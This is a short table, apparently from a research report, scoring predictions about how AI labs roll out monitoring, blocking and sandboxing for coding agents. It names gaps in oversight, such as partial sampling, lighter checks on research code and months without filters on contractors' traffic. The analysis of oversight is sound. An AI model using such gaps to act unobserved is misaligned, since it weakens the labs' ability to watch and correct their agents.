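### How well the predictions fit

| Prediction | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact monitoring comes before blocking | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all began by reviewing coding agents' work afterwards; Anthropic later added blocking | Supported for safeguards that judge behaviour; wrong if sandboxes count as blocking |
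| Existing identity systems come before new infrastructure | Anthropic and Google adapted defences against human insiders, but OpenAI sandboxed test agents that shared a credential | Mixed; wrong for training and testing |
| Measures that slow research come last and have the most exceptions | Partial sampling, lighter checks on research code and OpenAI's late microVM rule; against it, Anthropic's costly changes in April | Partly supported; cost of Anthropic's monitoring not disclosed |
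| Labs underprovide safeguards that outsiders can't check | Eleven months without filters on contractors' traffic; gaps in monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI | Plausible but unproven; details of the worst known weaknesses not disclosed |
| Incidents, law and outside review increase adoption | New blocking and stronger sandboxes after July; fixes after METR's tests | Well supported for incidents, partly for reviews; effect of disclosure laws on safeguards not disclosed |
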